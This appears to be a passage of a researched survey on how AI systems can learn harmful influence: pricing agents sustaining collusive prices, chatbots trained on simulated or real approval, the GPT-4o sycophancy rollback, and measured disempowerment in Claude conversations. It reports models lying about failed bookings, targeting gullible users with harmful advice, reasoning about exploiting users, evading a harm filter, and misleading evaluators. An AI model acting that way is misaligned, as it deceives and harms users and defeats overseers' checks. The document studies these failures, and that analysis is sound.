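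Influence can be credited even if the retaliation doesn't deter every profitable deviation. It depends on whether the learners would have settled on high prices if their prices had not affected what their rivals did next. Calvano and colleagues came close to testing this in 2020. When they removed the learners' memory, so that neither could respond to the other's last price, Δ was only slightly higher than the coarse set of prices could explain by itself (about 12%). When they made the learners count each period's profit only 35% as much as the previous period's, Δ fell to 16%. Both changes also affect how well the algorithms learn, so they don't perfectly isolate the effect of one period's price on the next. But the results suggest that most of the 85% depended on that effect, so credited influence describes the result best.

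Buyers can also pay too much when pricing systems aren't rewarded for any such influence. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that simpler systems, which neither punish rivals nor learn threats, also produce high prices. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier result of this kind, in which sellers ignore their competitors when they estimate demand. These sellers then underestimate how strongly buyers react to price, so they charge too much.

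### Newer language models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price over the last 50 periods was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives a Δ of 43%. Two sellers that both charged $1.79 throughout would have earned about 32 each, so prices must have varied widely around that average.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a pilot with GPT-6-Luna in the same market. It counts a market as collusive from the second period in which both prices lie between the midpoint of the competitive and monopoly prices and 20% above the monopoly price. Three of five markets became collusive within 30 periods, at periods 13, 21 and 23. Each of these three then ran for ten more periods under each of three conditions, for 30 periods per condition. Both prices were in the collusive range in all 30 periods with the original sellers,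 in 9 with one seller replaced by a fresh copy, and in 1 with both replaced.

Coordination depended on the particular partner, as it did for the re-matched Q-learners. But the fresh copies started near the price ceiling in their prompt, so replacing a seller raised prices instead of restoring competition. The two markets that did not become collusive also stayed above the monopoly price, where both sellers earn less than they would by charging it. Some of these high prices may therefore reflect only where the sellers started, so the objection about unfinished learning applies to language models too.

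Undercutting is more tempting when products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that agents like those of Fish and colleagues also keep prices high in these markets. Standard pricing algorithms tend towards the competitive price under the same conditions.

Unlike Q-learners, language models are also sensitive to instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents instructed to be patient raised prices by 22% with the model DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with a more recent closed model. Instructing patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered their average price to $1.04, 29% below the competitive price of $1.47. But the effects of wording are hard to predict. Fish and colleagues modified their second prompt to say that earlier profit is preferable to later profit,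 which should make the threat of retaliation matter less. The average price hardly changed, and the models' plans mentioned price wars more often.

All these experiments are simulations, and it is uncertain how well they describe real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers have found evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices, but according to Calvano and colleagues, such studies typically can't identify the mechanism.

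## Chatbots trained on simulated users' approval

The language models in the pricing experiments relied on what they had learned from text, and nobody trained them on the profits they earned. Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings, as OpenAI did in part for its GPT-4o update of April 2025. This training selects for responses that earn good ratings, in a system that has already learned a great deal about people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this can produce. They call the unwanted result "feedback gaming", which means getting good ratings from people by harmful means such as deception or flattery.

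### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had another language model write about 130,000 opening situations, and never used the same one twice in a run. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose part other language models play.
2. A language model rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, as the user would.
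3. The researchers label the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad, which makes ten of each in every 160. The labels stand in for a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. A training algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the replies in good conversations more likely and those in bad conversations less likely. The updated chatbot then starts the next round.

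This algorithm needs only one label per reply, while the usual methods need people to compare two replies to the same message. Nothing in the loop describes the users or explains why a reply rated well, and new behaviour enters only through random variation in what the chatbot writes. The loop is therefore blind selection, although the chatbot it trains can represent many things about people. A simpler loop that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

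### What the chatbot learned in four settings

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded feedback gaming.

| Setting | Situation | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence | 1 | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
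| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something risky | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | The user's question hints at their views | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot's behavior was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose wondered about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

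The same kinds of behaviour emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A language model judged the transcripts for harm in every setting except advice, where the researchers could count the simulated users who went ahead. The exact rates in the other settings therefore depend on that judge, but the examples leave little doubt about the direction of the change.

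### Targeting a susceptible 2%

Not everyone who asks a therapy chatbot about a bad habit wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users rated the chatbot highly for endorsing the habit, and the others rated it highly for advising against it. The chatbot also received notes on each user, presented as its memory of earlier sessions. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, for example, and the others as independent.

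When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to them and behaved well with everyone else. It harmed susceptible users about as much as it did when they made up a larger share of the population. In one example, the trained chatbot replied to two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in the character traits given in the notes. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that his wife should be more submissive.

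In a blog post with the same title, the researchers suggest that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. Two per cent of a million rated conversations is 20,000, which may be plenty to learn from.

The chatbot must also be able to tell the two groups apart. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The reply then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. Suppose also that 2% of users are susceptible and that a cue appears in the notes of 90% of them. If the cue appears for 1% of other users, a user with the cue has a 65% chance of being susceptible, so the harmful reply raises the expected rating. If the cue appears for 5% of other users, the chance is only 27%, and the harmful reply lowers the expected rating.

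Targeting therefore requires a user model, but it doesn't require a long horizon. Each therapy conversation had one turn, and the rating came immediately after the reply, so a myopic learner can find this strategy if it can distinguish between users.

The chatbot's model of the user can be very simple. In one follow-up experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Susceptible users had red possessions, such as a lucky armband, and the others had blue ones. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the notes described people as gullible. A planner relying on general knowledge of people would have no reason to expect this connection, so the chatbot must have learned it from the ratings.

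Other follow-ups removed the notes. When the opening messages differed clearly, the chatbot again learned faster than with the original notes. When they differed only subtly, it struggled to separate the groups in one turn but managed it in two. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to rely on the user's later replies, and 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

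In all these follow-ups, half of the users were susceptible. If only 2% were susceptible and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7% of the harmful conversations would be with susceptible users, and the ratings would discourage harmful replies. The 2% result thus depends on notes that separate the groups reliably. The version that Williams and colleagues published in 2025 reflects this. They write that training "can learn" to target a small minority, whereas in the earlier version they wrote that it will, and they add that the incentive depends partly on how easy susceptible users are to identify. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers explains that the notes partly stood in for what a chatbot could gather from very long conversations.

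### Whether the rating depends on changing the user

In the therapy setting, the simulated user already wants approval when the conversation starts, and the chatbot gets a good rating by giving it. If a real user relapsed after such a conversation, the relapse would come too late to affect the rating, so under the test for credited influence it would be a side effect, however serious. If a user's political views hardened after a chatbot agreed with them, that would be a side effect for the same reason.

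The booking setting is different, because the chatbot gets a good rating by making the user falsely believe that they have a reservation. Without that belief, the lie wouldn't get a good rating. This is credited influence on a belief, even though the belief may last only until the user arrives at the restaurant. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over the older "feedback tampering" partly because "tampering" suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what people value.

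In the advice setting, the chatbot's words can change what the user does, which changes the later rating. After the first reply, a language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that estimate to determine whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience and report it in their next message, which tends to raise their rating of the chatbot's second reply. The conversation's score is the average of the two ratings. Training reinforces both replies in a conversation labelled as good, so the first reply gets credit for the second rating.

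For example, a simulated transplant patient asked whether he could safely skip one dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained chatbot encouraged him to trust his gut. He then stopped taking the medicine and wrote that he felt free, and the chatbot congratulated him.

This resembles the strategy of Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, which showed people opposing articles because they would click more later. But the evidence for credited influence is less clear here, because the model that produced the ratings was instructed to treat the user as emotional and to penalise replies that refused to engage. An encouraging first reply may therefore have raised the first rating too. A version in which users decided in advance, regardless of what the chatbot wrote, would separate this effect from the effect of influencing the user. If the chatbot still learned to encourage them,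 the immediate rating would be enough to explain it.

Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead reliably to good experiences. They suggest that a chatbot could instead learn to identify the users for whom such actions would lead to good experiences in the short term, but they did not test this in the advice setting.

The researchers also tried training over as many as ten turns. Training became unstable, and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful than it did with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method, and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective once methods improve. Their results support only the claim that a short horizon is enough to produce harmful behavior.

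### Reasoning on a hidden scratchpad

After training, Williams and colleagues asked the therapy chatbot to reason on a scratchpad that the user couldn't see. They had not used a scratchpad during training, so the ratings had never directly rewarded any particular reasoning.

Some of what the chatbot wrote reads like a plan to manipulate users. When a user asked about a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, it wrote that she was easily influenced and that it would use this to its advantage. In another case, it wrote that it would endorse a man's beliefs about methamphetamine to keep him coming back.

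Far more often, however, the chatbot argued in its reasoning that the harmful reply was good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this RL-induced motivated reasoning (RL is reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot recommended it anyway and reasoned that the doctors were wrong. In another attempt, it misread the notes and concluded that he would die without the drug. It advised against the drug in one of 20 attempts, the only time the researchers saw reasoning change a harmful recommendation.

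The openly strategic passages are weaker evidence of planning than they appear. With milder instructions, the chatbot's reasoning was vague and usually appealed to the user's benefit, so the researchers told it to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation. The chatbot may have invented a motive to satisfy that instruction. The scratchpad also changed what the chatbot did. In the booking setting, the trained chatbot usually made up booking details without a scratchpad. With one, it stopped doing so but still didn't mention the error. The scratchpad text therefore can't simply be a record of how the chatbot produces replies without a scratchpad.

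Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent, because earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The chatbot may have predicted users' reactions internally. But a written plan can't have produced the behaviour during training, because the chatbot didn't write one.

The test with the doctors doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the chatbot's recommendations hardly responded to the user's welfare, but a chatbot that planned only for ratings would also ignore the doctors. A more direct test would add to the notes that this particular gullible user rates flattery low. A chatbot that planned for ratings should change its reply immediately, while one that had only learned to associate gullible users with encouragement might need more training first.

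When the researchers asked the trained chatbot whether recommending substance use could ever be excusable, it said no. Asking it directly was no more revealing than asking ChatGPT about collusion had been for Fish and colleagues.

### Standard tests and safety data

Williams and colleagues ran one existing test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Higher scores are worse.

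| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, and the booking chatbot, which had learned to lie, scored exactly the same. These tests contain no notes about a gullible user and no failed booking, so nothing in them prompts the harmful behaviour. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the susceptible users' traits to the test questions would make the scores much worse.

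The safety data came from existing collections of human judgements about which replies are helpful or harmless. The researchers mixed it into every round of training, and in some runs it made up 75% of the total. The safety data reduced harmful behaviour slightly in some settings but made little difference overall. Yet the therapy chatbot trained with it scored better than the original on all three tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would conclude that the safety data had worked.

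### Filters that removed the worst conversations

The other safeguard was a filter in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before they became training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

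In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the filter was removing nearly all the therapy conversations. According to the blog post, the chatbot extrapolated from the conversations that passed. The slightly more indulgent ones got higher ratings, and training pushed the chatbot further in that direction until it behaved in ways the filter would have blocked. If this is right, removing every harmful example isn't enough, because training on the ratings of the acceptable ones can still teach the chatbot harmful behaviour.

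In the booking setting, the filter failed in a different way. It could see the failed tool call, and its instructions explicitly counted hiding errors as deception. It caught lies about successful bookings but often missed attempts to make the user lose interest, and the chatbot learned to make those attempts instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about reading subtitles, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without ever mentioning the error.

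The chatbot didn't need to know that the filter existed to get around it, because selection favoured any behaviour that the ratings rewarded and the filter missed. Once the lies were gone from the training data, the best-rated conversations left included those in which the chatbot put the user off.

### Simulated users and real evaluators

The most serious objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote the users' preferences themselves. For example, they told the rating model that a susceptible overspender would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The booking tool failed every time. The same objection was raised against the simulated recommenders.

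Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how common it is. Their claim requires only that a minority of real users give ratings of this kind, and they offer several reasons to expect this: some people like having their views confirmed, while others rate a conversation before its bad effects appear, can't see what the chatbot has done, or deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

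The reply succeeds as an argument about what is possible, but it is less convincing as a guide to real products. In most of the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the chatbot and the rater, so the chatbot may have learned some habits that suit that rater better than they suit people. The results with Gemma-2 reduce this worry but don't remove it. The simulation also labelled the best and worst conversations consistently, while real people leave ratings irregularly. The researchers wanted to simulate occasional thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly, but found that language models were very bad at this.

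*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on human judgements. In the study, it led language models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to reading questions and faulty computer programs were correct.

In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the ordinary reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the models had no incentive to explain themselves well, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses from the ordinary reward. This experiment is close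 to the test for credited influence, because the perfect reward removes any benefit from persuading people, and the unwanted persuasion largely disappears.

Williams and colleagues argue that these findings, if anything, understate what real users' ratings would produce. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general, whereas a chatbot with notes on its user can adapt to that person. This is a good reason to expect more targeting from user ratings. However, Wen and colleagues' evidence supports only the claim that people mistake wrong answers for right ones, which is very different from giving a high rating to advice to take heroin.

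### From ratings to engagement

Companies may care more about how long people keep talking than about the rating of a single reply. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, smaller companies that make companion apps openly optimise for engagement. Training on conversation length would require crediting each reply with what the user does many turns later, and Williams and colleagues found this kind of training unstable.

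Chat logs give some idea of what such training might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations by heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

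These correlations don't show that romance keeps people talking. People who want long conversations may also be more likely to want romantic ones. But a selection loop could favour romantic replies even if they have no effect on conversation length. If developers labelled the longest conversations as good and reinforced every reply in them, romantic replies would be unusually common among the good examples. The chatbot would then become more romantic, and any harm to users would be uncredited. If romance does keep people talking, the same loop would produce credited influence.

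Training on engagement can also reward messages that users dislike. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment on whether companion apps keep people online by responding manipulatively when they try to leave. It compares curiosity, guilt, anger and enjoyment as possible explanations. Its hypothesis is that such messages may increase engagement without increasing enjoyment. Time spent doesn't distinguish a user who stays for ten minutes out of guilt from one who stays for pleasure, but ratings could, because the first user could give the chatbot a thumbs down.

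## Deployed chatbots selected for approval

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings from real people to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In both, OpenAI is describing its own decisions, but it gives unusual detail about the selection process.

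### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's updates start from a model that has learned to predict text. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

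The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, the update had passed through several stages at which OpenAI could have rejected it.

| Stage | What OpenAI used | Result |
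|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Several reward signals, now including thumbs up and down | Probably favoured agreeable answers |
| Choice of changes | A separate test of each change | Each looked beneficial |
| Offline tests | Questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
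| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Launch decision | All of these results | OpenAI followed the users' reactions over the testers' doubts |

OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. In its first post, the company also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have used them in some other way.

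Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems, including problems with deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try certain updates early.

### What the process needed to know

Neither of OpenAI's accounts requires GPT-4o to have foreseen its effect on users. Reinforcement learning needed only a score for each answer. The A/B test, an outer loop like those that choose between social media feeds, needed only totals for two versions. GPT-4o had learned from a great deal of human writing, so it may have predicted how people would react to praise. OpenAI doesn't report checking for this, so its accounts don't rule it out.

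The people who ran the process had information that it lacked. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, and some testers had expressed unease about the new version. By OpenAI's account, they launched it because they trusted favourable results from users; they did not intend it to flatter people.

It is less clear whether training rewarded the model for changing people. If users already enjoyed flattery, then, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, training would not have rewarded any later effect on them, such as greater confidence in a delusion. The A/B test could have counted some lasting changes in the model's favor, because it also measured how people used ChatGPT, and people who had become attached to the chatbot might have come back more often. OpenAI does not give the test's length or figures.

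In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. As with recommenders, a longer horizon could help or do harm. It might penalise advice that users come to regret, but it might also reward the model for making users dependent on its approval.

### Reported harms

OpenAI admits that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It also admits that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and over-reliance, but it does not say that any particular person was harmed.

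*The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user pretending to have an eating disorder. This shows what the model would say to someone who was ill, though the user had asked for the affirmations directly. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the GPT-4o update made this pattern much worse but did not start it. Such anecdotes can't show how often this happens, or whether the people would have become deluded anyway.

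The most serious claims are in lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that GPT-4o's validation of their son contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response. The boy died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that added the reward signal, so that signal can't have contributed to his death even if the allegation is correct.

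### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

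A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. The researchers therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude. In a severe case, they do so systematically.
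- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In a severe case, this covers many decisions in several areas of life.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe form, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 such conversations. The other two severe forms each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

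In the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, Claude validated what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Users then built on its answers. In some severe cases, it agreed that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These figures may be too low, because people who regret something often don't return to the conversation to say so.

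All these rates depend on Claude models, which screened the conversations and rated their severity. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a moderate case that Claude rated severe would still count as agreement. The exact rate of severe cases is therefore uncertain.

### How users rated these conversations

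Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across subjects.

When a conversation showed signs of an actual distortion, its rating depended on whether the user was likely to have noticed. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Conversations in which users' value judgements or actions had been distorted scored well below average, and the signs of these distortions often included regret. This fits OpenAI's complaint about short-term feedback, since users can mark a conversation down only for harm they have recognised by the time they rate it.

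These ratings don't show that users would have rated a disempowering answer above a better one. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who treat Claude as an authority may rate it highly whatever it writes. If so, selecting the highest-rated answer to a given message would not favor disempowering answers. Testing this requires ratings of several answers to the same message.

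### Best-of-N tests

In a best-of-N test, a chatbot writes N answers to the same message, and the test keeps the one that scores highest on a preference model, which developers have trained on human judgements. With N = 1, this is the chatbot's ordinary behaviour. As N grows, the chosen answers increasingly reflect what the preference model scores highly. The chatbot never changes, so any trend must come from the selection.

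Suppose one answer in five is disempowering, and the preference model's highest-scoring answer is chosen from N samples. If the model always scores disempowering answers above the others, the chosen answer is disempowering with probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. If it always scores them below the others, the probability is 0.2ᴺ, or 0.16% for N = 4. If its scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the probability stays at 20%.

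Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule:

change in the rate of a trait = N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where g is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for any other, and U is the share of the chatbot's answers to that message that score no higher. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the trait is unusually common among answers near the top. If the chatbot never produces the trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't create it. The same logic applies to idealised reinforcement learning, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

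Sharma and colleagues ran a best-of-N test on 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. The chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, chose among them. For comparison, the researchers added one selector that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them.

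Stronger selection by the standard preference model did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. A model that reliably scored such answers below the alternatives would have lowered the rate, so this one must sometimes have scored them above available alternatives. But it did not strongly favor them, although the raw user ratings suggest that people do. One reason for this difference may be that the model's training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. Another is that the higher user ratings may partly reflect who was rating. The language model that classified the answers was also inconsistent, which would make a real trend harder to detect.

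A flat average could also hide opposite effects of selection on different prompts. Shapira and colleagues found such a split for a narrower behaviour, agreement with a user's factual mistake. They added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user to factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models, which score answers as preference models do, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The rate of agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest.

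In the paper's theory, the bias comes from the people who compare answers. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with a message over answers that correct it, a reward model fitted to their judgements will favour agreement too. The paper conjectures that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief being corrected. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own messages with a thumbs up or down, but the paper doesn't test the conjecture.

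### Flattery learned from text

A chatbot might instead flatter people because it imitates text in which people agree with one another. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models agreed with users' stated views about as often before reinforcement learning as after it. They suggested that the models had learned this from online discussions between like-minded people. If so, approval ratings might contribute little to the flattery.

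By contrast, on the same collection's questions about research on language, OpenAI's base model davinci, which was trained only to predict text, sided with the user about half the time, as it would by chance. Two models that OpenAI had trained further did so more than 90% of the time. Learning to imitate ordinary text therefore doesn't always make a model agree strongly with users, and how much it agrees may depend on the text and the wording of the prompt.

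Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, doesn't always make models more agreeable. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether 56 open models would give way when a user endorsed a wrong answer to a question on which the model had preferred the right one. On average, they gave way 17% of the time when the user was very unsure and 47% of the time when the user was very sure. Small tuned models could be easier to sway than their base versions. Large ones were usually harder to sway, mainly because tuning had strengthened their initial preference for the right answer. These findings are consistent with the GPT-4o episode, since a model can resist false answers to factual questions and still praise a bad plan.

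Even a large rise in sycophancy during preference training doesn't prove that people rewarded flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the open model OLMo-3-7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled when it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers trained 15 models on pairs of answers from different "teacher" models. The more sycophantic the teacher behind the preferred answers was, compared with the teacher behind the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. As the title indicates, this can happen even when the answers are neutral. A chatbot can therefore acquire sycophancy from another model without anyone having rated a flattering answer highly.

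The best-of-N tests separate selection from imitation most cleanly, because they hold the chatbot fixed. When agreement rises with N, the text the chatbot learned from can't explain the rise. Imitation still determines how often the chatbot produces agreeable answers for selection to favour. The GPT-4o episode also points to selection, since each update goes through new training after the text-prediction stage. It is weaker evidence because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the data.

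### After the rollback

The problem continued after the update was withdrawn. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers can't attribute the rise to those models. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

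ChatGPT users also continued to complain. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. One user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT 5 supplied illness statistics without question, which kept the anxiety going. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, an estimate based on keyword counts. All of this evidence is self-reported. The researchers also found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought and valued affirmation, so some high ratings for agreeable answers may not be mistakes.

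Some newer models did better in direct tests. For *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 192 messages in which a user describes manipulative, selfish or callous behaviour and asks for validation. They sent the messages to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next, all released in 2024 or 2025. About 90% of the replies corrected the user and 4% reinforced the behaviour. Claude never reinforced it and GPT-5 rarely did. Qwen3-Next corrected every serious case but reinforced 23% of the mildest ones, such as a user reporting on siblings' spending to win their parents' trust. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with human annotators on 83% of a sample. Each test was a single message, whereas the severe reality distortions in Sharma and colleagues' examples typically developed over dozens of exchanges.

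## Language models that reason about the person they address

OpenAI's accounts leave open whether GPT-4o predicted how people would react to its praise. Outsiders can't determine this because the update was withdrawn, but they can ask other language models to describe a user, look for traces of that description in the models' internal activity, and alter those traces. Several groups did this in 2026. Another group asked models to change people's minds, and in one incident a model tried to manipulate strangers without being asked to.

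### Unstated assumptions about the user

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that models flatter people because they misjudge what people want. They collected requests for personal advice, messages about quarrels, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, keeping only the forum posts whose writers had been in the wrong. They then asked language models for the three most likely descriptions of each writer. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 28% and 27% of their answers about the forum posts, respectively. In answers about ordinary chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

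A description that a model gives on request may play no part in its ordinary replies. To check, Cheng and colleagues had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user seeks emotional support, wants validation, is right, or wants objectivity. They then took two open Llama models, whose internal activity researchers can read, and fitted a formula that predicts each score from that activity:

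ŷ = v · h + b.

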